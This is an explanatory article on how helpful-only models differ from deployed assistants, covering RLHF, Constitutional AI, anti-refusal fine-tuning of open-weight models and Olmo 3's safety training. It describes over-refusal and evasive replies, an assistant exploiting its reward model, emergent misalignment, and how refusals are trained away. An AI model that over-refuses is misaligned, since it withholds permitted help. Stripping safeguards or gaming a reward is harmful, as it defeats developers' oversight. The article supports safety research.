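# Helpful-only models and the safety training that turns a base model into a deployed assistant

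## From base model to assistant, and what a helpful-only model is

A helpful-only model is a language model that its developer has trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. For example, it will explain how to break into a house. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI make helpful-only versions of their models for internal work, mostly to find out what a model can do when it does not refuse, and they seldom let outsiders use them. Public chatbots are other versions of the same models that refuse some requests and usually run behind further safeguards.

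A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training gradually adjusts. Developers train it in two phases. In pre-training, the network learns to predict text, which produces a base model. Post-training is all the later training that turns the base model into an assistant, including training to follow instructions and to refuse some requests. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a chosen set of examples. A helpful-only model is one that has gone through post-training but had the refusal training left out or undone.

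### What a base model does with a prompt

A base model continues documents. Given the first lines of a news story, a computer program or a quarrel on a web forum, it produces text that could plausibly come next. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) includes a sample from the base model behind Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the story, a woman named Linda wants a former colleague to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself, and in the model's continuation he writes her a lukewarm reference. Predicting such a passage takes some grasp of what people want and hide from one another, just as predicting the next line of a worked multiplication takes arithmetic. Developers start by training a model to predict because it acquires these abilities in the process, even though, as Marks and colleagues point out, a predictor is not what developers ultimately want.

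A base model does not reliably treat a request as something to carry out. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) attributes this problem in GPT-3 to its training objective, which was to predict the next word of internet text rather than to perform a user's task. In OpenAI's example, GPT-3 was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. It replied with four more requests of the same kind, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. This is a sensible prediction, since the prompt could easily come from a list of exercises, but it is useless as an answer. Fortune (2022) described the difficulty as an alignment problem in OpenAI's only commercial product, alignment being the field's word for getting AI systems to do what people intend.

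A user can get a base model to act somewhat like an assistant without further training. If the input looks like a transcript, with a human's turn followed by a turn for a character called "Assistant", the most likely continuation is what such an assistant would say. Some researchers put sample conversations before the real one to make the pattern of helpful replies clear. Marks and colleagues describe an early case that used fourteen. The result is a rudimentary assistant, but the model is still predicting text, and a change in the framing can change the kind of character whose lines it predicts.

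### The stages of post-training

Developers therefore train base models to follow requests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this with GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, called labelers, and trained the model in three steps.

The first step was supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Labelers wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, some from customers and some from the labelers themselves, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Most people can judge an answer faster than they can write one, so in the second step the labelers ranked several of the model's own answers to each of 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, which is higher for answers the labelers would probably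 prefer.

The third step was reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns from scores on its own answers. The model answered 31,000 more prompts without human labels, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization adjusted the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A developer can then collect new rankings on the improved model and repeat the process. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

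Labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers about 85% of the time. Yet the whole procedure used less than 2% of the computing power and data used in pre-training. OpenAI described it as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users had found hard to elicit by prompting. If pre-training supplies most of a model's abilities and post-training mainly determines which of them users see, then a model that declines to answer a question may still be able to answer it.

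A reward model learns whatever preferences people train it on, so the same method can train for things other than helpfulness. If those people prefer full answers to dangerous questions, the assistant will learn to give them. OpenAI warned at the time that a model which follows instructions better may also be easier to misuse. It said the remedy was for models to refuse certain instructions, but that getting them to do so reliably was an open research problem.

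Safety training, which developers also call harmlessness training, addresses this problem by teaching a model to refuse harmful requests or limit the help it gives. It is part of post-training and uses the same methods as the rest, example answers and rewards, with different content. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested training on example answers. They added between 100 and 2,000 harmful instructions, paired with safe replies (mostly refusals), to 20,000 ordinary instructions and answers, and fine-tuned several small open models on the mixtures. Models trained only on the ordinary instructions sometimes complied with requests for help in committing crimes. Adding a few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the data, made the models substantially safer without noticeably lowering their scores on standard tests of ability.

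With too many safety examples, the models began to refuse harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill weeds. Bianchi and colleagues call this over-refusal "exaggerated safety", and they tested for it with 50 safe prompts that contain alarming words ("Where can I shoot a photo?"). Their largest model had only 13 billion parameters, so the 3% figure may not hold for the systems of 2026. But every developer who trains an assistant to refuse harmful requests has to decide how much over-refusal to accept.

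System-level safeguards come last and are separate from the model's weights. In 2022 OpenAI already listed content filters, monitoring for misuse and a review of customers' applications before launch. The most common filters today are classifiers, smaller models that read a request or an answer and can block it or send it elsewhere. A system prompt, the block of instructions that a developer places before the conversation, can also help prevent harmful answers. xAI's *Grok 4 model card* (2025) reports that Grok 4 refused far more harmful requests when the system prompt contained the refusal policy, because the model then reasoned explicitly about whether a request fell under it. An operator can delete a system prompt or switch off a classifier without retraining the model. Neither is included with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and train further.

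### One harmless request and one harmful one

A second example to set beside the earlier moon-landing prompt is an instruction to write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house, like those in the data Bianchi and colleagues used.

The base model treats both as openings of documents. The first yields more exercises for teachers. The second might yield a list of similar titles, a newspaper column on home security, a scene from a crime novel, or an actual guide. It might even yield a refusal, if the surrounding text resembles writing in which people refuse such requests. The base model has no policy of either helping with burglary or refusing to, and a patient user who frames the document cleverly may well get usable instructions.

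The helpful-only model treats both as requests and fulfils them. InstructGPT's reply to the first began by describing people going to the moon. A helpful-only model answers the second with the guide, and the user doesn't need clever framing, a false story about being a locksmith, or repeated attempts to get it.

A deployed assistant explains the moon landing in much the same words. It declines to write the guide, either because safety training has made refusal the likely answer or because a classifier has stopped the exchange before the answer reaches the user. These can look alike to the user, but someone who obtains the weights can run the model without the classifier, while the trained refusal remains unless someone trains it away. The hard cases lie between the two requests. A homeowner who has lost the keys and wants to get in through a window needs some of the same information as the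 burglar, and an assistant with too much safety training will refuse to help the homeowner.

### What the term covers

"Helpful-only" describes one version of a model, which usually exists alongside others. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, notes in its glossary that one model may have versions for different purposes, with different tools or with different safety measures. Much confusion comes from statements about "the model" that are true of only one version.

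*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a formal definition of a helpful-only model. It describes a "pre-mitigation model" as one that refuses no queries and is at least about as capable as the released version on uncontroversial subjects. Pre-mitigation tests use this model, and post-mitigation tests use the version with safeguards. The capability condition separates a helpful-only model from a base model. Neither has had safety training, but a base model may answer a chemistry question with more chemistry questions, and testers learn little from that about how much chemistry it could teach somebody.

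The condition about refusals is an ideal that real models can miss. In the 2023 experiment, the models trained only on ordinary instructions complied with harmful ones only occasionally. Other open models of that period had unintentionally been taught to refuse, because their training data contained conversations in which ChatGPT refused requests. Bianchi and colleagues mention one, Vicuna, that would not say how to kill someone. Leaving out safety training therefore does not guarantee a model that never refuses, and anyone who relies on a helpful-only model has to measure its refusal rate.

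A jailbroken model is a deployed model that a user has tricked into complying. It differs from a helpful-only model because jailbreaking doesn't change the weights, so the model may refuse the next request, or the same request in other words. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) used a helpful-only version of OpenAI's o3 as a stand-in for the most that an attacker could get from the public o3 by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful question into innocent-looking parts. A helpful-only model gives a rough upper limit on what an attacker could get, but doesn't show how close a given attacker would come to it.

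A permissive version of a model for vetted customers is also different from a helpful-only model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the models' tests, safeguards and risks, describes two configurations with identical weights. Mythos 5.1, the version for approved users, has looser safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. It still refuses malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models, and the card lists a helpful-only version separately.

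### Two ways to make one

The older way to make a helpful-only model is to train a model to be helpful and leave out the harmlessness training. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a paper from Anthropic, describes an example. Crowdworkers compared pairs of answers for helpfulness and, in a separate collection, for harmlessness, where they wrote prompts meant to draw out harmful replies. Because the two datasets were separate, the researchers could train one model on the helpfulness data alone and another on both, and the second was significantly more harmless. They also used the purely helpful model as the starting point for training a harmless assistant. A pipeline like this produces a helpful-only model as an intermediate step, and keeping it takes little more than saving a copy.

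But Bowen and colleagues observe that developers may train for several objectives at once, including refusal. If examples of refusals are in the same batches as examples of good cooking advice, the model never reaches a point where it has learned to help but not yet to refuse. A developer who wants a helpful-only model then has no earlier copy to go back to and has to make one deliberately.

One way to do so is anti-refusal training, which starts from a model that refuses unsafe prompts and rewards it for complying with them. Wallace and colleagues did this to gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, in an additional stage of reinforcement learning. Refusals of unsafe prompts fell to nearly zero, and after slight changes to the training settings, the model kept its performance on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Outsiders can do something similar to any open-weight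 model with supervised fine-tuning alone, as Bowen and colleagues did with Meta's Llama 3 family. Those models refused much less often, and their accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous chemistry held steady.

Anthropic's 2026 system card says only that different versions exist during training, including a helpful-only one without any safeguards, which is consistent with either origin.

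How a helpful-only model was made seems to matter little for measuring its knowledge. The results on gpt-oss and Llama 3 are fairly good evidence of this, because the refusals went away and the test scores stayed the same. They are weaker evidence that nothing else changed. A model that never learned to refuse may differ from one that was rewarded for complying with harmful requests in ways that a science test would not measure. One reason to check for such differences is emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. Researchers trained models to write insecure code in reply to simple programming tasks, and the models also began to express a wish to harm humans in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Marks and colleagues suggest that this happens because each training example shifts the model's picture of what sort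 of character the assistant is. If they are right, the effect of rewarding compliance would depend on whether the compliance suggests an obedient character or a malicious one.

### What developers use them for

Some helpful-only models are used in research and to help build other models. Experiments on refusal need a version that does not refuse, for comparison, as in the work on Llama 3. A developer training a classifier to recognise dangerous answers needs examples of them, and an assistant with good safety training is a poor source.

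Helpful-only models are used mainly to measure dangerous capabilities. Refusals make such tests misleading because a refusal gets the same score as not knowing the answer. The released version of gpt-oss scored 0.0 on one set of open-ended biology questions because it refused to answer them, and someone who saw only the score might think the model was harmless. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) summarises an Anthropic experiment that avoided this problem by using Claude with its safeguards removed. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, another also had this version of Claude, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The comparison shows how much the model adds when it does not refuse. More recently, Anthropic ran the helpful-only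 variant of Mythos 5.1 through a simulated influence campaign, where it scored in the range the company associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the targets were simulated people and the test no longer seemed hard enough to separate strong models from one another.

Keeping a helpful-only model is also a security risk, because a thief who copies its weights has no refusals left to remove. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that a company may take on extra risk if it makes such a model purely for testing, outside its normal training process. They propose restricted access and good security practice. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* likewise asks companies that sign it to give their evaluation teams access, as appropriate, to the version with the fewest safety measures, "such as a helpful-only model version, if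 it exists", and to protect that access properly. The words "if it exists" allow for a company that trains helpfulness and refusal together and so has no such version. But the Code still requires that company to run tests that draw out at least as much ability as the relevant misusers could, and it names fine-tuning among the methods.

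## Anthropic's assistants of 2022: the helpful-only model as a step in training

In 2022 Anthropic described two methods for training an assistant, both involving a helpful-only model. In the first, researchers used it mainly as a comparison for an assistant that also learned to avoid harm. In the second, it wrote the training examples for a harmless assistant. The largest of these models had 52 billion parameters, which is small for 2026, but the two papers explain in detail how training introduced refusals and what drawbacks they had.

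### Helpful, honest and harmless

The aim behind both methods came from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), which defined an aligned AI as one that is helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at the task and asks for details it needs. An honest one gives accurate information and expresses the right amount of uncertainty. A harmless one avoids offensive or discriminatory language, politely refuses to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb, and ideally recognises disguised requests for such help. Askell and colleagues admitted that all three criteria were partly subjective, and they expected helpfulness to the user to conflict with harmlessness to others whenever a user wanted help with something harmful.

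Anthropic's definition of helpfulness made an exception for harmful tasks, so a model that explained how to build a bomb would not count as helpful. The helpful-only model appeared when researchers dropped this exception and collected data on helpfulness and harmlessness separately.

The 2021 assistant was mostly a base model with a 4,600-word prompt of sample conversations. None of the samples showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, yet the model often avoided harmful behaviour. Askell and colleagues attributed this to the polite personality the prompt suggested.

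### Two sets of comparisons

In April 2022, Bai, Jones and colleagues moved from prompting to reinforcement learning in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two answers at each turn, and they chose one before going on. For the helpfulness dataset, they asked for help with any task involving text and chose the more helpful and honest answer. For the harmlessness dataset, they tried to make the model misbehave, which is called red-teaming, for example by asking for help planning a bank robbery. They chose the more harmful answer to see how far the bad behaviour would go, and the researchers treated the other answer as the better one.

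The first round produced 44,000 comparisons on helpfulness and 42,000 on harmlessness. Later rounds, some with models that the researchers retrained about once a week, added 74,000 on helpfulness and only 2,000 on harmlessness.

Bai and colleagues mostly let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. When the researchers picked a group of workers to keep working with, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. Anthropic's researchers also judged a sample of the response pairs the workers had compared, and agreed with them only about 63% of the time, where chance would have given 50%. The models therefore learned about harm largely from the intuitions of a small group of people.

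### How a comparison becomes a reward

Anthropic calls its reward model a preference model. Only differences between its scores mean anything, since adding ten points to every answer would change nothing. If the better answer scores r_good and the worse one r_bad, the model's predicted probability that a person will prefer the better one is:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_good − r_bad))

This function is called the sigmoid of the score difference. It is 0.5 when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as the better answer's score rises further above the other's. Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how wrong the prediction was. Here the loss is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. Askell and colleagues had used the same loss in 2021, in a slightly different form.

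Suppose the reward model scores the answer the crowdworker preferred at 2.0 and the other at 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the model gives the crowdworker's choice a probability of 0.82, and the loss is 0.20. If the crowdworker had preferred the answer scored 0.5, the probability would be only 0.18 and the loss 1.70. Training adjusts the score difference in proportion to one minus this probability, so the mistake moves the scores more than four times as strongly as the correct prediction does.

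Reinforcement learning on these scores carries a risk, because the reward model is only an imitation of human judgement, and an assistant that strays far from the text it started with may find answers that score well but that people dislike. Bai and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for straying:

total reward = reward-model score − 0.001 × KL divergence

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. It is the average, over answers the new model writes, of the natural logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become. An answer that has become 100 times more likely contributes about 4.6. The divergence usually stayed below 100 in these experiments, so the penalty rarely exceeded 0.1 points, which is small compared with the gap of 1.5 in the example. Bai and colleagues thought the penalty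 might be entirely unnecessary.

Anthropic's researchers saw this risk in one experiment. They split the comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, and trained assistants against only one of the two. Both reward models gave the assistant similar scores for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used in training gave higher scores than the other, probably because the assistant had started to exploit that model's errors. Collecting new comparisons of the newest models' answers and then retraining helped more with this problem than the penalty did.

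### Helpful-only against helpful and harmless

The helpful-only assistant was far easier to provoke into harmful answers than the one also trained on harmlessness data. Crowdworkers who judged only helpfulness preferred the helpful-only assistant, though the other was still very helpful.

Harmlessness training seems to have done little damage to the assistant's answers to easy requests. The researchers hired professional writers to write exemplary conversations, then asked crowdworkers to compare the writers' answers with those of the two assistants. The workers preferred the helpful and harmless assistant to the writers 56% of the time and the helpful-only assistant 51% of the time. Bai and colleagues warned against reading much into this result because many of the writers' questions were easy. On standard tests of other abilities, large models generally did better after the training, while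 small ones did worse.

The clearest evidence of conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness came from the reward models. A model trained only on helpfulness data did much worse than chance at predicting which answers people had marked as less harmful, and the reverse was also true. A model with no information about harm would have scored around 50%. Scoring well below that means the model consistently rated the more harmful answer higher, as one would expect if the fuller reply to a question about robbing banks looks more helpful.

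Reward models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data could handle both, and larger ones did so more easily. When Bai and colleagues gave harmlessness examples ten times their usual weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for the smallest reward model, which had 13 million parameters, and by 1.5% for the 52-billion-parameter model. They suggested that larger models were better at telling harmful requests from reasonable ones.

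Some of the conflict also came from how the researchers had collected the data. Early versions of the assistant recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. A reply such as "I can't answer that" scores well on a red-teaming prompt and is much easier to learn than being useful. Workers had always picked the more harmful answer and continued the conversation from it, so the data contained many examples of behaviour to avoid but very few good replies to bad requests. The researchers wanted the assistant to act more like a "hostage negotiator", explaining its objection and trying to talk the person out of the plan. As a stopgap, they used more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. They expected some of the conflict to remain even with better data.

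### Constitutional AI, step by step

In December 2022, *Constitutional AI* described another way to get such replies. The researchers kept the human comparisons for helpfulness but replaced the human labels for harm with a short list of written principles, the "constitution". They hoped this would end evasive answers, make the training goals readable, and let them change those goals without collecting tens of thousands of new judgements.

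The first stage produces examples, starting with a helpful-only model and a large set of red-teaming prompts. Crowdworkers wrote about 42,000 of these prompts, and a language model wrote another 140,000. In the paper's example, the user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the helpful-only model agrees and recommends an invented app. The researchers then instruct the same model to identify ways in which its answer is harmful, unethical or illegal, and it writes that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. Next, they instruct it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. In the new answer, the model advises against the hacking and mentions the legal trouble it could bring.

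The researchers repeated this four times for each prompt, each time drawing one of 16 principles at random. The first revision usually removed most of the harm, and later ones made smaller changes, some of them odd. In a sample about shoplifting, the model wrote in its fourth critique that discussing illegality might be too intense for young children, presumably because one of the principles was about what was suitable for them. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and for large models, asking for a revision without a critique worked nearly as well. The researchers kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

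Next, the researchers removed the instructions and critiques, paired each original prompt with its revised answers, and fine-tuned a fresh base model on the pairs. They mixed in the helpful-only model's answers to ordinary requests so that the new model would stay useful. The harmless assistant was therefore trained on text that the helpful-only model wrote, but didn't start from that model's weights.

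The second stage is reinforcement learning. The new assistant writes two answers to each red-teaming prompt, and another model, usually a base model, gets a multiple-choice question about which one better fits a principle. Under one principle, the better answer is the one a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The reward model is trained on the probabilities that the judging model assigns to the two options, so if the first gets 70%, the reward model learns to predict 70% instead of treating that answer as certainly better. The reward model was trained on about 183,000 of these AI-made comparisons and 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness. The rest of the procedure was the same as in April.

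In one variant, the helpful-only model was the judge and reasoned in writing before choosing. It then usually gave one option a probability near 100%, and assistants trained on such labels gave more extreme answers. The researchers fixed this by limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

The first stage matters because reinforcement learning can only reward answers that a model produces. If an assistant never gives a thoughtful reply to a harmful request, reinforcement learning has no such reply to reward. Fine-tuning on the revisions makes these replies common before the scoring begins.

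### Why a refusing model would be a poor start

Training a harmless assistant this way starts with a model that will help someone hack a neighbour's wifi, because the critique needs a harmful draft to correct. If the first draft about the wifi were "I can't answer that", there would be no harm to critique, and the revision would probably be another refusal. A model fine-tuned on thousands of such pairs would learn to be evasive, the fault that the researchers wanted to remove.

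A refusing model might also fail as a critic. The critique takes place in the same conversation as the harmful request, and *Constitutional AI* notes that Anthropic's earlier assistant could get stuck giving evasive replies for the rest of a conversation after an objectionable question. If asked to explain what was wrong with an answer about explosives, a refusing model might well decline to discuss explosives. The judge in the second stage has a similar job, because it must read two answers to a harmful request and say which is worse. These are inferences from how the method works. A model with only mild refusals might manage well enough, and a base model was good enough for the judging.

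A drawback of Constitutional AI is that a developer must first make a model with no harmlessness training, and more helpfulness training makes that model more harmful. The researchers used a separate model to rate the harmfulness of answers to 64 red-teaming prompts from 0 to 4. The helpful-only model's answers became more harmful as training went on, while the answers from assistants with harmlessness training became less harmful. The researchers think the helpful-only model was growing more willing to assist with dangerous tasks, such as making anthrax. In April, Bai and colleagues had suggested that developers might one day mix alignment training with other training, or do it first, to avoid producing unaligned models along the way. Constitutional AI instead made such a model part of the process.

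### What the method achieved

After the first stage alone, the new assistant was less harmful than the helpful-only model but more harmful than the assistant trained on human labels for harm. It was also less helpful than either. Reinforcement learning then made it less harmful than both, as judged by crowdworkers, without a great loss of helpfulness.

The new assistant was also almost never evasive. Asked why prisons are full of Black and Brown people, the earlier helpful and harmless assistant replied that it could not respond to the content, while the new one discussed racial bias in the justice system. The earlier assistant also declined to answer a question about the best career path for a woman, and the new one suggested following whatever she was passionate about.

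The comparison somewhat favored the new method. The researchers had told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, but the older assistant had learned from data collected before that instruction existed, so it had been rewarded for evasive replies that the judges now marked down. This probably exaggerates the difference in harmlessness scores, though the sample answers from the two assistants clearly differ.

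Some overtrained assistants scolded users, or ended replies to nearly any red-teaming prompt by assuring the user that they were valued and cared for. The researchers reduced this behavior by rewriting the principles, for instance by asking the judge to avoid preachy or overreactive answers. A similar correction with human labels would have required new instructions and another round of data collection.

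People still wrote the principles, many of the prompts and the example critiques, and they made all the helpfulness comparisons. *Constitutional AI* acknowledges that the method also makes it easier to train harmful systems, particularly with the first stage, which needs no reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues had raised the same worry about reward models, since anyone who can train for harmlessness can reverse the sign of the reward. They cite a case in which a bug accidentally flipped the sign while researchers were fine-tuning GPT-2 on human preferences, and the model learned to write fluent text with the most negative sentiment it could.

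### The constitution since then

Anthropic has used Constitutional AI to train its Claude models since 2023. In *Claude's Constitution*, a post about Claude's first set of principles, the company argued that explicit values are easier to understand and adjust than values a model learns from large amounts of human feedback. OpenAI also came to train models, including GPT-5, on written policies.

Anthropic replaced the original constitution in January 2026. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) described the change as a move from a simple list of principles towards teaching the chatbot how to think. Amanda Askell, the first author of the 2021 paper, wrote most of the new text, and Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts of it. They also credit several Claude models with contributions. Anthropic's *Alignment* page still describes the team's task as keeping future models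 helpful, honest and harmless.

According to Anthropic's announcement *Claude's new constitution*, the constitution has a more central role in training than its predecessor did, and the company uses it at several stages. Claude uses it to generate training data, including material that helps the model learn and understand the constitution and conversations in which the constitution might be relevant. Similarly, in the 2022 method, a model wrote the examples for its successor. But Anthropic keeps many details of its current training private, and the announcement's description would fit whether or not that training starts from a helpful-only model.

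Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* of 2026 covers the company's mainline models for general access. Anthropic says that some models for specialised uses don't fully fit the document. A helpful-only version for internal testing would presumably be another exception.

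## Olmo 3: a safety stage published in full

In late 2025 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, released a family of language models called Olmo 3, along with nearly everything it had used to train them. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists the data, the training code, the logs and copies of the models from each stage. Most developers who release a model's weights do not release its training data. With Olmo 3, anyone can read and count the examples used to teach the model to refuse, and test the model before and after each step.

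Safety scores did not consistently rise with the amount of safety data. The step with the largest share of safety data made one version of the model easier to jailbreak, and another version's safety scores improved most during a step with no data labelled as safety.

### The models and their safety tests

Olmo 3 models have 7 billion or 32 billion parameters. Ai2 turned the base models into two kinds of assistant. Olmo 3 Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly. Both went through supervised fine-tuning, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning. The larger Think model took about 56 days to train on up to 1,024 graphics processors, at an estimated cost of $2.75 million. Post-training took about nine of those days. The base models had already seen some assistant-like text, because the team added instructions and reasoning traces late in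 pre-training.

The team's safety score is the average of six tests. Four consist mainly of harmful prompts, many of them written as jailbreaks. A fifth, WildJailbreak, has 2,000 disguised harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones in the same style. The sixth, XSTest, has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that sound unsafe. Bianchi and colleagues took their 50 test prompts from an early version of XSTest.

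Harmless prompts have little weight in this average, so a model that refused every request would score about 82 out of 100. K2-V2, another open model the team tested, scored 88.5 and beat every version of Olmo 3 Think, although it answered only 5.7% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts. The two halves of WildJailbreak are more informative separately, as in this table for the 32-billion-parameter models.

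| Training step | Safety prompts in the data | Harmful jailbreak prompts refused | Harmless look-alikes answered | Safety average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, supervised fine-tuning | 86,224 (3.8%) | 17.6% | 99.2% | 64.8 |
| Think, preference tuning | 11,881 (5.9%) | 17.5% | 99.6% | 65.3 |
| Think, reinforcement learning, 750 steps | no safety category | 25.6% | 99.7% | 68.8 |
| Think, reinforcement learning, 2,300 steps | no safety category | 71.7% | 92.3% | 83.6 |
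| Instruct, supervised fine-tuning | 110,295 (5.1%) | 83.5% | 86.9% | 92.1 |
| Instruct, preference tuning | 26,671 (10.3%) | 51.5% | 99.6% | 88.9 |
| Instruct, reinforcement learning | no safety category | 60.5% | 98.8% | 89.5 |

### Supervised fine-tuning

The safety prompts came from three public collections. CoCoNot, the smallest, comes from a 2024 paper on when a model should not comply with a request. The other two, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, come from the same research projects as two of the six tests. The three collections together supplied 86,224 of the 2.25 million examples for the larger Think model, while one set of mathematics problems supplied almost nine times as many. Mathematical reasoning also tends to be long, so safety's share of the text is probably smaller than its share of the examples.

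The simplest kind of safety example has only a prompt and an answer. In one from Bianchi and colleagues, the prompt is a request for a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house. The answer contains an apology, a refusal to give information that goes against the law, and an offer to help with something legal and ethical instead. An example for Olmo 3 Think also has a reasoning trace between the prompt and the answer.

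Ai2 generated these traces and answers by giving prompts from its earlier Tülu 3 project to DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The team checked answers in areas such as coding and mathematics for correctness, but its filtering figures include no comparable check on whether R1 had refused the right prompts. After this step, the Think model refused only 17.6% of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts, despite about 40,000 training examples from the same collection. The low rate may come from R1, since a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1 refused just 13.7%.

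For Instruct, the team took the Think model after supervised fine-tuning and trained it on a new mixture without reasoning traces, in which answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 replaced those from older models such as GPT-3.5. Refusals of harmful jailbreak prompts jumped to 83.5%, and the model also began to refuse about one in eight of the harmless look-alikes. Better example answers could account for much of the jump. But the Instruct mixture also had more safety examples, and the model no longer reasoned before answering, so the scores alone don't show how much each change contributed.

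### Preference tuning

The second step used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. It keeps the sigmoid formula from Anthropic's preference models but replaces the reward model's score with a measure of how far training has shifted the assistant towards an answer:

score = 5 × average over the answer's tokens of ln(new probability ÷ starting probability)

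Tokens are the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes. At the start of training, the model has not changed yet, so both answers in a pair score zero and the formula gives the preferred one a probability of 0.5. If training then makes each token of the preferred answer 2% more likely and each token of the other 2% less likely, the scores become about 0.1 and −0.1, and the probability rises to 0.55.

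Most preference datasets record somebody's judgement of which answer is better. Ai2 built Think's without such judgements, taking the preferred answer from Qwen3 32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the rejected answer from a version of Qwen3 with only 0.6 billion parameters. Ettinger and colleagues found that the contrast between the two answers mattered more than the quality of the better one. Training an early 7-billion-parameter Think model to imitate the larger Qwen's answers made it worse, while training it to prefer them to the small model's answers improved its average score.

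Preferring the larger model's answer works for mathematics because the larger model is nearly always better at it, but its answers are not necessarily safer. Qwen3 32B refused only 12.6% of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts when it reasoned first, and 25.7% when it did not. If it fulfils a disguised harmful request well and the small model fulfils it badly, the pair teaches the model being trained to comply well, even though the prompt comes from a safety dataset.

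The scores fit this explanation. Preference tuning left the Think model's refusal rate on jailbreaks unchanged at about 17.5%. The Instruct model started much higher, and its rate fell from 83.5% to 51.5%, although safety prompts made up a tenth of the data. The 7-billion-parameter Instruct model's rate fell less, from 80.9% to 72.5%. But both Instruct models also answered many more harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The Instruct data also included pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged, so the larger Qwen's behavior may be only part of the cause.

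### Reinforcement learning

The last step trained the model using rewards for its own answers. A program checked mathematical answers against the correct solution, ran the model's code on test cases, and verified that answers followed precise instructions. For general chat, a language model graded the answers, sometimes against a reference answer. The Think model trained on about 105,000 prompts in these four areas, and Ai2's breakdown of the prompts has no safety category.

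Training for the first release of the larger Think model stopped after 750 steps, when its safety average had risen by only 3.5 points. Ai2 then continued the run to 2,300 steps and released the result as Olmo 3.1. Refusals of harmful jailbreak prompts rose from 25.6% to 71.7%. Ettinger and colleagues attribute gains in mathematics, reasoning and instruction following to the longer run and describe most other benchmarks as largely unchanged, but the safety average rose by almost 15 points.

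The chat prompts may explain the gain. About 7,100 of them came from Tülu 3's training data, which was also the source of the safety prompts for supervised fine-tuning. If some of them were harmful prompts with refusals as reference answers, the grader would have rewarded the model for refusing. Or the grader may have preferred cautious answers in general. The prompts, grading instructions and models are public, so a researcher could check both explanations. The longer run also made the model more likely to over-refuse, and the share of harmless look-alikes it answered fell from 99.7% to 92.3%.

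None of this training removed dangerous knowledge. Ai2 also tested its models on 734 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. The larger Think model answered 59.8% correctly after supervised fine-tuning and 67.3% at the end of the longer run. The version that refused the most jailbreaks also scored highest on these questions, which its refusal rates alone would not show.

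### How much safety data a model needs

Ai2 also tested its training mixtures with and without safety data, but the published results measure only abilities such as mathematics and coding, not safety. Adding safety data to a small test mixture for Think raised the average score from 39.2 to 40.9. In a similar test for Instruct, the average fell from 29.0 to 27.0, and one coding score dropped from 23.2 to 14.0. Leaving safety prompts out of preference tuning lowered the average from 54.3 to 51.0. These were small development runs, and the coding score in the preference-tuning tests varied widely whichever kind of data the team removed, so the effect of safety data on these abilities remains unclear.

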